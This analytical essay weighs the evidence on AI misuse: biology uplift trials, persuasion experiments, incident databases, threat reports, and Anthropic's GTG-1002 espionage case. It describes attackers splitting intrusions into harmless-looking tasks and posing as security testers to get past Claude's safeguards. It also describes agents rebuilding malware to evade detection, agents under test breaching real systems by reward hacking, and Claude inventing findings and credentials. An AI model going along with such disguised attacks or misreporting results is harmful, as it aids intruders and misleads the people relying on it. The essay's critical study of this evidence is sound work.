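The participants' notebooks show that many people had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces but the wrong assembly method. That left only 29 people with any chance of success, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate for the manual part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of the 21% (12 of 56) that the original records imply.

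That does not establish that correct advice would have produced 41% success for everyone, because people who chose the wrong DNA might also have been worse at lab work. SecureBio also has some stake in the argument, because it helped create a written test whose practical relevance the trial put in doubt. But the counts are specific and come from the notebooks, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, agrees about the advice. He told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

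Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's inexperience. They base this mainly on their own years in laboratories. The trial gives their argument some support, since 55% of the novices without AI completed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because of the tacit knowledge involved. The plasmid and virus tasks are evidence against it, because very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

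Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions better. If so, the trial already underestimates the help a novice could get from AI today, though only a new trial could measure by how much. Participants in the original trial finished in August 2025, and the results came out six months later, after developers had released newer models. GovAI would like a trial every six months, and considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

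Positive results stay useful longer than null results. If a 2025 model helped people, a better model with the same safeguards will probably help them at least as much, so the positive result remains useful as a rough minimum. A null result sets no such minimum and becomes less relevant with each new model. The internet-only groups used for comparison also become less realistic over time. In 2025, Hong and colleagues already had to remove AI summaries from ordinary search results to create such a group. Comparison with this kind of group still shows what AI adds to the older internet, but fewer and fewer people use the internet without AI.

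### What the Report means by "real-world"

The 2026 Report's section on biological weapons states that "evidence of real-world uplift is mixed". Bengio and colleagues contrast Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial, which they call a "real-world uplift study", with earlier studies that found small effects or none.

The adjective "real-world" is misleading. Bengio and colleagues explain the term by describing a comparison of how well people perform a task with and without AI, so "real-world" appears to mean that people took part. In Anthropic's trial, the participants spent up to two days writing a document for a grader. They didn't have to buy equipment or handle a pathogen, and they had no wish to harm anyone. The same sentence in the Report does mention proxy tasks, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that AI had helped somebody acquire a weapon. "Controlled planning trial" would have been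 a better description.

Bengio and colleagues give less weight to the earlier studies because the participants may have been unrepresentative, the samples were small, and the models have since improved. The improvement in models is a good reason. The objection to sample size is hard to reconcile with their use of Anthropic's trial, whose groups of eight to ten were smaller than those in OpenAI's study of 100 people. Later in the same section, they do say that larger studies are needed to confirm the newer results.

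"Mixed" was a fair summary of the evidence available in December 2025. The two studies of February 2026 suggest that AI gives novices a large advantage when they have to produce an answer or a plan, but a small and uncertain one when they have to make something work in a laboratory. These findings are compatible because the tasks differed. The models and participants also differed, so the kind of task may not explain the whole gap.

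Testing the dangerous task itself would give the most direct evidence, but it may be illegal. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who publish their findings, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Publication can also create "information hazards", meaning information that can do harm if it spreads. A paper that described exactly where novices went wrong with a dangerous virus, and which advice helped them, would help other novices do the same work. Some evaluators therefore publish few details or withhold their results altogether, and much of the relevant government data is classified. Hong and colleagues worked with a harmless virus and still had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publication before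 they released their results.

A proxy task avoids most of these problems, but nobody has measured how far its results differ from those of a real project. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials, splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying the plasmid assembly. They also barred participants from studying at home or asking another person for help, which a real attacker could do freely. It isn't clear whether these differences raise or lower the estimate of uplift. AI might be more valuable to somebody who has to set up a laboratory alone, or it might make no difference to somebody who cannot obtain the materials at all. GovAI treats it as an open question whether randomised trials over- or underestimate the real effect.

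### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can test the activity itself. Changing a volunteer's mind about a policy issue doesn't violate a treaty or require a laboratory. The largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, had 76,977 participants, about 500 times as many as the laboratory trial in biology. The AI shifted people's views on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. Without a human comparison, that figure shows that AI can persuade people, but not that a propagandist would gain by using it. Experiments that include a human comparison tend to find little or no advantage for AI. In a study of 25,982 people, text written by AI moved opinions by 9 points and text written by humans by 8. In another, which used real covert propaganda as the human baseline, the human text did slightly better, at 23 points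 to the AI's 21.2.

A large sample makes an estimate more precise without making the experiment more realistic. The participants had agreed to read the message or talk to the model, whereas a propagandist must first get people's attention, which often costs more than writing the message, and then compete with everyone else trying to persuade them. Up to their December 2025 cutoff, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread outside the laboratory, or more effective there than human efforts. AI companies that investigated influence operations found few signs that people had widely shared the material, and of the content that social media users saw flagged as misleading, only about 1% was classified as AI-generated. Both findings come from industry sources. The clearest sign of an effect in ordinary life comes from a fairly innocent use. By one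 estimate, consumer complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints written by people.

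## Records of misuse in the real world

Records of real cases are needed to show that attackers use AI, because experiments can show only that it would help them. These records come from journalists, companies that investigate attacks or run AI services, and victims who go to the police. Most of these people want to inform readers, protect customers or catch criminals, and few set out to measure misuse, so the cases that get recorded depend a good deal on who was looking.

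### How a case gets into the record

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Language models then read a summary of each event that concerns AI and label it an incident if AI led to harm, a hazard if AI could plausibly have led to harm, and unrelated otherwise. A total of "incidents and hazards" therefore includes events in which no harm occurred. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of cases.

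Human editors at the AI Incident Database work from sources that the public and experts submit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires editors to check that a source describes a specific event with harm or near harm, and that the harm probably would not have occurred "in substantially the same way" without AI. An example of near harm is a scammer cloning somebody's voice and a bank employee intervening just as the victim is about to send money. Editors attach new sources about a recorded event to its existing entry, so ten articles about one fraud count as one incident.

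An incident can meet the condition about AI even if AI did not increase the harm. A scam with a cloned voice meets the condition because it could not have happened in that form without AI, even if the criminal would otherwise have stolen the same sum with a forged email. The editors also have to rely on what the sources allege, and Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not independently settle whether each allegation is true.

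Threat intelligence reports describe attackers that a security firm, AI developer or agency has observed, so they depend on what that organisation can see. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated for clients, activity in Google's own model Gemini, and the group's research. An AI developer without a security business mostly sees its own users. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to identify 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and then summarised what each had done. It had banned more accounts, but analysed only those for which it had enough detail. Attackers who leave a lot of detail may well be busier or less careful than the rest, so percentages from this sample can't be applied to attackers in general.

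Police usually record a crime only after a victim notices and reports it. Someone then has to write down that AI was involved, which the victim may not know. For example, a father who sends money to a caller imitating his daughter may never learn whether the voice was AI-generated or a person's impression.

### What the records miss

Bengio and colleagues write that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. They also describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters. Such executives and their employers have an obvious reason not to publicise the loss.

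Surveys can reach victims who never filed a complaint. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2%, or roughly 350 people, said that somebody had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Surveys miss people who don't know that such images of them exist, but unlike a collection of news stories, they can provide an estimate of how common the abuse is. For AI-generated content in general, Bengio and colleagues find that most of the evidence still comes from incident databases.

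News coverage is also uneven. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented in the AI Incident Database. A small shop that loses a week's takings to a phishing email, for example, is unlikely to appear there. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports in the same database, also describes the database's statistics as heavily affected by sampling bias.

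Several sources can also share the same gap or describe the same case. A tracker from MIT uses a language model to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database, so its charts have the same bias and cannot independently confirm the database's trends. Threat intelligence reports can overlap too. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* covers a report by the security company TrendAI on how Russia, China, Iran and North Korea use AI. The report combines TrendAI's research with investigations that others had already published, and one of its most significant Russian cases came from Anthropic. A policymaker who read both companies' reports might count that case twice.

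Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers with a capable open-weight model can run it entirely offline, outside any oversight. The model's developer then has no account to ban or conversation to read. Investigators may find the malicious code on a victim's computer but may not be able to tell whether a model wrote it. Skilled and cautious attackers have the most reason to work this way, so developers' records may overrepresent careless ones.

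Some people misuse AI through stolen accounts. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ перетворює кібератаки на конвеєр*, which covers a Google report from November 2026, describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal a company's login details or access keys and run AI models at its expense. In some cases this cost the company more than $100,000 in a day. Until someone notices the charges, the AI developer may see only unusually heavy use by a legitimate customer.

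### Why more recorded attacks may not mean more attacks

Even a perfectly accurate set of records would be hard to turn into a claim about harm, because the number of recorded attacks depends on two things:

recorded attacks = actual attacks × share detected

Bengio and colleagues cite an industry report of a 32% rise in "identity-based attacks" in the first half of 2025. These attacks target the accounts and passwords people use to log in. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways that recorded attacks could rise by 32%.

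| | Actual attacks | Share detected | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Only attacks increase | 1,320 | 50% | 660 |
| Only detection improves | 1,000 | 66% | 660 |
| Attacks fall while detection improves | 880 | 75% | 660 |

Nobody could tell these three apart from the records alone. Nobody knows what share of attacks is detected, because that would require counting the attacks that everyone missed.

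AI can raise or lower the share of attacks that are detected. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that Google found automated attack tools can generate recognisable network traffic and leave forensic evidence, which makes some operations easier to spot. But in the Russian campaign that LBC describes, AI agents rebuilt the attackers' malware each time security software caught it, until the software no longer detected it. It is therefore unclear whether the records overstate or understate the growth in attacks.

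A count of "AI-enabled" attacks is harder still to interpret, because somebody must also recognise that the attacker used AI. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that such attacks nearly doubled in a year, according to CrowdStrike, which sells security software. Some of that increase could be due to better recognition. Even a real doubling need not mean more attacks overall. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a year and the share that use AI rises from 10% to 20%, AI-enabled attacks double from 100 to 200 while the number of victims stays the same.

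In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, makes the claim in the title and adds that these actors' operations have benefited. If he is right about their use of AI, "AI-enabled attacks" will soon include all attacks, and the category may eventually stop being useful.

The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* compares the number of incidents with the number of AI-related events in the news to try to correct for growing interest in AI. It finds that reported incidents are increasing but that their rate relative to all AI-related events is stable. Much of the increase may therefore come from the growth in news about AI. Harm could still be growing, because if AI use, news about it and harm from it all doubled, the rate would not change. A related OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards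 reported by the media*, tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes, including cyberattacks. These figures are also proportions, so a theme's share can fall while its number of cases grows.

A convincing claim that AI has increased attacks would need a baseline, a comparison group and a consistent count. The baseline is an estimate of how many attacks there would have been without AI. The previous year's total is a poor substitute because attacks might have risen for other reasons, such as more businesses going online.

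A comparison group helps to estimate that background change. Suppose that attacks of a kind AI makes easier rose from 1,000 to 1,320, while similar attacks that AI hardly helps with rose from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two increases:

(1,320 − 1,000) − (1,200 − 1,000) = 120 attacks

This estimate depends on the assumptions that both kinds of attack would have grown equally without AI and that detection improved equally for both. A suitable comparison group is hard to find, and if every attacker already uses AI, none exists. A developer's ban might allow a temporary comparison, since the attackers lose access on a known date, but they can switch to another model the same day.

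A consistent count keeps the same definition and coverage over time. A security firm that gains customers will see more attacks even if each customer suffers no more than before. The OECD changed its monitor's classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases since. Until it finishes, a trend that spans that date may partly reflect the new method. The monitor also collects articles about an event for only four days. It is likely to record later articles as a separate event, so it could count an event twice if the story stays in the news.

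Human editors have trouble with counting too. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss disinformation campaigns, which journalists often describe as one long operation even though they contain many separate harmful events. An editor could reasonably record one incident or hundreds. The current guide by Atherton and McGregor allows separate entries for a campaign and some of the incidents within it. This helps people look up a case, but anyone who adds up the entries will count some events twice.

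These requirements concern only the number of attacks. An estimate of severity would also need data on the damage from each attack, because one disabled hospital can matter more than thousands of failed password guesses.

### Strong evidence of use, weak evidence of its effect

These problems help to explain why Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 Report, found strong evidence that attackers use AI in cyberattacks but were uncertain about its overall effect. Their conclusion is reasonable because the two findings need different evidence. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish that attackers use AI, even if those cases are unrepresentative. Estimating the overall effect requires representative data, which incident databases and threat intelligence reports do not supply.

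Bengio and colleagues are less cautious in the body of the same section, where they state that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale" and treat only its exact impact on attack frequency as unknown. The more cautious version in the key points fits the evidence better. Investigators can time an individual attack, so they can learn something about speed from single cases, but not about the overall scale of attacks.

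Evidence that attackers use AI became much stronger during 2026. In February, Google wrote that attackers were beginning to show interest in building agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions with little supervision. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers. According to CyberInsider, the group's third-quarter report included a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large-scale theft of login details in less than six hours.

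Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic thinks there is a real risk that AI will develop exploits (ways to take advantage of a software flaw) at scale, but considers it less pronounced than the risk that attackers will work faster, more widely and with fewer resources at every stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports this under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", which matches the 2026 Report's view that AI had mainly accelerated or scaled up existing methods.

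Google's November report describes more automation. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* explains how AI agents compare a program's code before and after a security update to find the flaw the update was meant to fix. The agents then write and test an attack on anyone who has not installed the update. Google's researchers also found a server with a program called exploit_agent, which found flaws in web software and exploited them. Coin Insider reports that this was the first time the researchers had seen attackers fully automate both stages, and that evidence on the server indicated the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

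PaperCut makes software that manages office printers. According to RBC-Ukraine, attackers with help from AI began attacking hundreds of companies four days after two flaws in PaperCut servers were disclosed, and took only minutes to gain administrator rights over a victim's network. How much time AI saved depends on how long attackers used to take with similar flaws.

RBC-Ukraine also reports that the number of exploited vulnerabilities nearly doubled between January and August 2026. This is a count of detected cases with no comparison group, so it doesn't show that AI caused the increase. The number of AI-written exploits that don't work has grown as well. Defenders have to take time to check them, but counting them would exaggerate the danger. Hultquist told Hindustan Times that attackers still mostly target "known, unfixed issues", with much greater speed and scale. If so, the harm also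 depends on how slowly organisations install updates, which may have nothing to do with AI.

The 2026 reports therefore do not change the Report's split verdict, though they make the use of AI more certain and provide somewhat better evidence that it speeds up particular operations. They also show that people still direct most of the attacks. LBC reports that TrendAI found no evidence of Russian hacking campaigns that ran entirely without human supervision. Google distinguished the automated stages it had observed from a fully autonomous intrusion.

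### Breaches by AI agents under test

The 2026 Report calls an attack of that last kind "end-to-end" and states that nobody had reported one in the real world. The nearest case before its cutoff was an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which people still made the critical decisions.

No malicious user was behind the 2026 breaches, in which AI agents under test got into real organisations' systems. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* contrasts "mindless, reward-hacking bots" (systems that chase a high score by unintended means) with the human hackers who find AI tools very useful. The two problems need different responses, because developers can reduce accidental breaches by isolating their tests better, but that would not stop a criminal.

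The breaches do not count as observed use, because that requires a malicious actor, but they could still appear in some of the same records. The AI Incident Database accepts both accidental and deliberate harm, and a victim's computer logs may look much the same in either case. Anyone who uses a database to count misuse has to exclude cases without a malicious actor.

Whether the breaches contradict the Report's sentence depends on what counts as an attack. If an attack requires an attacker who means harm, the breaches don't contradict the sentence, and Google's November findings still fall short of a counterexample. If an attack only requires an AI system to break into a real organisation without a person carrying out the steps, the breaches cast doubt on the sentence. Even then, one could object that the testers had supplied the tools and the instruction to hack something, or that a break-in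 isn't a complete attack unless the intruder steals or damages something. Bengio and colleagues don't define "attack" precisely enough to settle this.

The breaches matter more for explaining why nobody has reported an autonomous attack. In December 2025, a plausible explanation was that AI systems could not manage one outside a simulation. That explanation is now much weaker, because the agents got into systems that nobody had built for them to attack. The other possible explanations are mostly about people. Criminals may lack access to the best models, prefer to stay in control of an operation that could send them to prison, or have carried out such attacks without anyone noticing. The breaches don't show which of these is right, and a developer's test may involve computing budgets and model versions that a criminal can't get.

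### Biological weapons and the absence of public cases

Public records contain much less about biological weapons than about cyberattacks, partly because governments classify the information. Bengio and colleagues consider classification a particular obstacle where states use AI. An intelligence agency that discovered a state using AI to develop biological weapons might tell nobody for years, to protect its sources. Security firms make many cyberattacks public without any government's permission, because they have customers to warn and products to sell.

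The public record is sparse, but The Next Web lists biological misuse among the seven areas of harm in Anthropic's September report. A developer mainly sees what people ask its model, though, and a request for help with dangerous biology does not reveal whether the person had a laboratory or seriously planned to use one.

A lack of recorded misuse is informative if cases would probably have become public. Suppose three groups had used AI to work on a biological weapon, and each independently had a 90% chance of public exposure. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.1³, or 0.1%, so silence would be strong evidence against the existence of three such groups. If each had only a 5% chance of exposure, the chance of silence would be 0.95³, or about 86%, so silence would be very weak evidence. Atherton and McGregor's warning that a lack of records "is not evidence that a sector or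 country has no incidents" is therefore good advice about their database, but too strong as a general rule.

A biological attack that killed thousands of people would be hard to hide, so the absence of publicly known cases is good evidence that none has happened. Investigators might still struggle to establish whether an outbreak was deliberate, or whether AI had contributed to it. Early planning is much easier to conceal, especially if the planners use an open-weight model on their own computer, so the absence of public cases is much weaker evidence that nobody has prepared for such an attack.

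Even a reliable record of no attacks is weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk, because such attacks are rare. If they happened on average once every 20 years, the chance of none in a three-year period would be about 86%. If AI had doubled the rate, that chance would still be about 74%.

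## Evidence reported by AI developers

Companies that sell AI models or computer security supplied many of the tests and records discussed so far. These companies often have the best view of misuse, because a developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do. They also stand to gain or lose from what readers conclude. The 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues marks these sources with an asterisk and leaves readers to decide how much to discount them.

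### What the asterisk means

A reference gets an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it, or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. The rule is simple to apply and lets readers quickly see where a claim comes from. But it measures only affiliation, which is a poor guide to quality, so a careful experiment gets the same asterisk as a product announcement. Even a paper Bengio co-wrote, about monitoring models' intermediate reasoning, has one.

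A source without an asterisk may still have ties to industry. The rule does not cover funding, so a university study that AI companies paid for would have no asterisk. The Frontier Model Forum's publications have none either, presumably because the Forum is a consortium of AI companies rather than a for-profit company itself. The threshold for authors is also somewhat arbitrary, since a paper with ten authors gets an asterisk if six are company authors but not if five are.

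Counting each source once gives these totals:

| Part of the 2026 Report | Sources | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section on cyberattacks | 92 | 32 | 35% |
| Table of threats within that section | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| Section on biological and chemical risks | 81 | 18 | 22% |

Microsoft published two of the 11 starred sources in the table of threats. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Check Point, CrowdStrike, Dragos, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler published one each. The three unstarred sources come from the World Economic Forum, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the EU's diplomatic service.

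Six of these ten companies mainly sell security. The rule mentions only AI companies, so the writers must have interpreted the term broadly. This makes the asterisk less informative, because security firms and model developers have different interests. A security firm benefits if people are alarmed about attacks, while a developer may want to advertise its model's power or play down the harm it does.

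Some claims in the cyber section depend on industry sources more than the section's average suggests. Two rows of the table cover hacking itself, one on the theft of data and login details and the other on the development of attack tools. All eight sources for those rows have an asterisk. The three sources without one support only the rows on phishing and influence operations. In the main text, the passage on how attackers already use AI cites five documents, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The Report's claim of "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI therefore depends heavily on documents from these three companies.

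The 22% for biology is misleading in a similar way, because many of the sources without an asterisk are about specialised biological tools, DNA screening or vaccines. Bengio and colleagues cite one Anthropic document eight times in their biology section, and it is their only source for the trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Their graph comparing models with experts uses data only from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

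### The espionage case of November 2025

The 2026 Report also includes a case of observed use reported by a developer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it found, and notified the authorities and, where it thought appropriate, the targets.

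The attackers had built software that split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Most of their hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs.

A person chose the target of each attack. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed the results and decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected login details, worked out which systems they opened, and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the use of the login details and decided which data to take.

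Anthropic reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90% "of all tactical work independently". Tactical work appears to mean carrying out the steps of an attack, rather than choosing targets and approving each new stage. Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude, but did not publish a calculation.

The percentage of the work done by Claude depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Claude's share of the total time could be anywhere from 86% (60 of 70 minutes) to 99% (240 of 242 minutes). Its share of the decisions to move from searching for flaws to exploiting them would be zero, because people made them all.

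Anthropic also estimates that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort, but this may be too low because Anthropic can see only what happens on its own platform. It would have no record, for example, of an attacker checking by hand whether a stolen password worked. Some checking of this kind must have been necessary, because Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data, including login details that did not work. The attackers also had to build their software, and the estimate may not include that work.

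Anthropic argues that the speed of the operation, several requests a second, proves that Claude was working autonomously. That speed does prove that nobody was typing each request, but an ordinary script can be just as fast, so speed is better evidence of automation than of independent judgement by Claude. A record of how Claude chose its next step would be stronger evidence of such judgement, but the report includes no transcripts.

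Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish "indicators of compromise", traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers that other defenders can look for in their own records. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that the report gave neither indicators nor any hint of how Anthropic had identified the group. He called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted in Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, also criticised the lack of indicators and thought that existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools.

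Other critics doubted how autonomous the attack was. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that several independent experts questioned this, though Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found that opinion was split. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, some researchers thought current agents could not do what Anthropic described, and the low success rate undermined the claim of a dangerous new capability. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports a suspicion that Anthropic had played down the human role for marketing.

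The missing indicators are the most serious of these problems, because without them the public cannot verify the attribution or the intrusions. The success rate matters less, because nobody has published the same group's success rate without AI, and a few breaches of major companies and government agencies could make an espionage campaign worthwhile. The claim that agents were incapable of such work looks weaker since AISI's 2026 tests, in which models took over a simulated company network, although those tests used newer models.

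Anthropic's report already addresses some of the criticism. In it, Anthropic concedes that people made the key decisions, that Claude invented results and that most of the attempts failed. A company interested only in publicity would probably have left out some of this. Anthropic also says it shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some of them may have technical evidence that the public lacks. It does not explain why it withheld the indicators from everyone else.

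The case is good evidence that attackers used Claude in a real operation, since Anthropic could observe this directly. It is reasonable evidence that Claude carried out many of the steps with little supervision, but the 80–90% figure is too poorly defined to compare with any other case. It is weak evidence that AI increased harm, because a well-resourced state group might have broken into the same organisations without it. Bengio and colleagues sensibly present the figure as something "one AI developer reported", but they describe it as a share of "the effort involved in an intrusion", which is broader than tactical work.

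### What "could not rule out" means

The 2026 Report also uses developers' decisions about their own models as evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. In 2025, each company added safeguards to at least one model because of concerns about biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues summarise the companies' reasons.

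| Company | Model | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking | Treated both as "High capability" as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant thresholds, but could not rule out that further testing would |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | The model triggered an early warning alert for chemical and biological risk |

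None of these conclusions is a finding that the model helps novices make a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they lacked definitive evidence. An early warning is a reason to act before a model reaches the dangerous level.

To see how failing to rule out an effect differs from finding one, suppose that a company wants to know whether its model at least doubles novices' chance of success. An uplift study will produce a range of plausible values for the ratio between the success rates with and without AI. These ranges are invented:

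| Plausible values of the ratio | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.4 | It can rule out a doubling |
| 0.5 to 4 | It can't rule out a doubling, but it hasn't found any uplift either |
| 2.5 to 6 | It has found that the model at least doubles success |

Small studies produce wide ranges, so a company that tests very little often cannot rule anything out. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is a real example of the middle row.

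Being unable to rule out a catastrophic harm can be a good reason for a company to add safeguards, but the decision to add them isn't proof of the danger, because the company deliberately set a low bar. Readers can better judge the evidence from the test results behind the decision, which may be stronger or weaker than the decision suggests. Anthropic, for example, had a positive result from its planning trial.

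Three companies made similar decisions within a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely on similar tests and the later ones knew what the earlier ones had decided. The decisions are still informative because these were the first models to cross each company's threshold. The most likely explanation is that models had become more capable, though the companies may also have become more cautious.

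In June 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim than that uplift could not be ruled out. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which reports its tests of those models, states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nonetheless judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons. The two judgements are compatible because a model could be very helpful with known weapons without making it possible to develop new ones.

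The Mythos 5 judgement is about people who already have considerable resources, whereas the 2025 decisions were mainly about novices, so the judgement does not confirm the 2025 concerns.

### What developers leave out

Developers' reports of misuse usually omit the figures needed to calculate a rate. A company may publish the number of malicious accounts it found without saying how many accounts it examined or how many users it had. Bengio and colleagues note that weekly users of ChatGPT rose from 200 million to 700 million in a year. If the share of users who were criminals and the proportion of them that OpenAI caught had both stayed the same, the number of cases would have risen to 3.5 times its earlier level. A reader who saw only the number of cases might conclude that AI had become much more attractive to criminals.

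Developers also choose which cases to publish. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. The list doesn't show how many other groups Anthropic knew about or why it left them out. The numbers are Anthropic's own labels, so another company may not be able to tell whether it already tracks the same group under a different name.

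Test results are often incomplete too. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, which adds to the secrecy in biology, where details are already withheld because they could help someone cause harm. Without the missing information, outsiders can't tell whether a reassuring result came from a hard test or an easy one.

Each developer sees only the activity on its own platform. If an attacker writes malware with one company's model and phishing emails with another's, each company sees only part of the operation. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in the case of GTG-1002, but says the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". Records of Claude use can't establish whether this is true.

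A developer can benefit from exaggerating misuse, because a dramatic case advertises the model's power and catching the attackers makes the company look vigilant. Anthropic opens its summary of the GTG-1002 case by recalling its recent argument that AI models had become genuinely useful for cyber operations, and its full report advises security teams to experiment with AI for defence. The advice may be good, but Anthropic sells such AI, so it has a commercial reason to present AI-assisted attacks as a turning point.

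Developers have an equally real incentive to downplay misuse, because evidence that a model helps criminals can put off customers, attract regulators and delay a profitable release. Threat reports are probably more prone to exaggeration, and safety tests before a release more prone to reassurance, but this is only a rough guide. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by discounting every developer's claim by the same amount. Claims that embarrass the company, such as Anthropic's admission that attackers got past Claude's training with a cover story, deserve more weight.

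Excluding developers' evidence would still be unwise, because often nobody else has it. The organisations that GTG-1002 attacked would have seen intruders using familiar tools, and might never have learned that an AI model was operating them. Researchers also need the developer's cooperation to study a model without its safeguards, unless its weights are public. If Bengio and colleagues had excluded every starred source, the two hacking rows in their table would have had no evidence.

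### When five reports are only one

Readers naturally become more confident when several publications agree. Whether they should depends on where each publication got its information. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose that a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%, and that each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true. If five reports are independent, their ratios multiply:

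¼ × 3⁵ = 60.75, which is a probability of 60.75 ÷ 61.75 ≈ 98%

If one source makes the claim and the other four repeat it, the ratio of 3 counts only once:

¼ × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 43%

The repeats add no evidence, because they would have appeared whether or not the original claim was true. A reader who mistook them for independent reports would be almost certain of a claim that is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

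The 80–90% figure for GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic's report. The 2026 Report, articles by heise online and TechRadar, and a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, all repeat it. Anthropic's "tactical work" became "intrusion activities" in heise online's article and "the operation" in the law firm's summary, so a reader could easily mistake these figures for separate estimates.

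The asterisk does not protect against this, because it depends on who published the source rather than where the data came from. Paul, Weiss is a law firm, not an AI company, so a citation of its summary would presumably have had no asterisk, even though the figure came from Anthropic.

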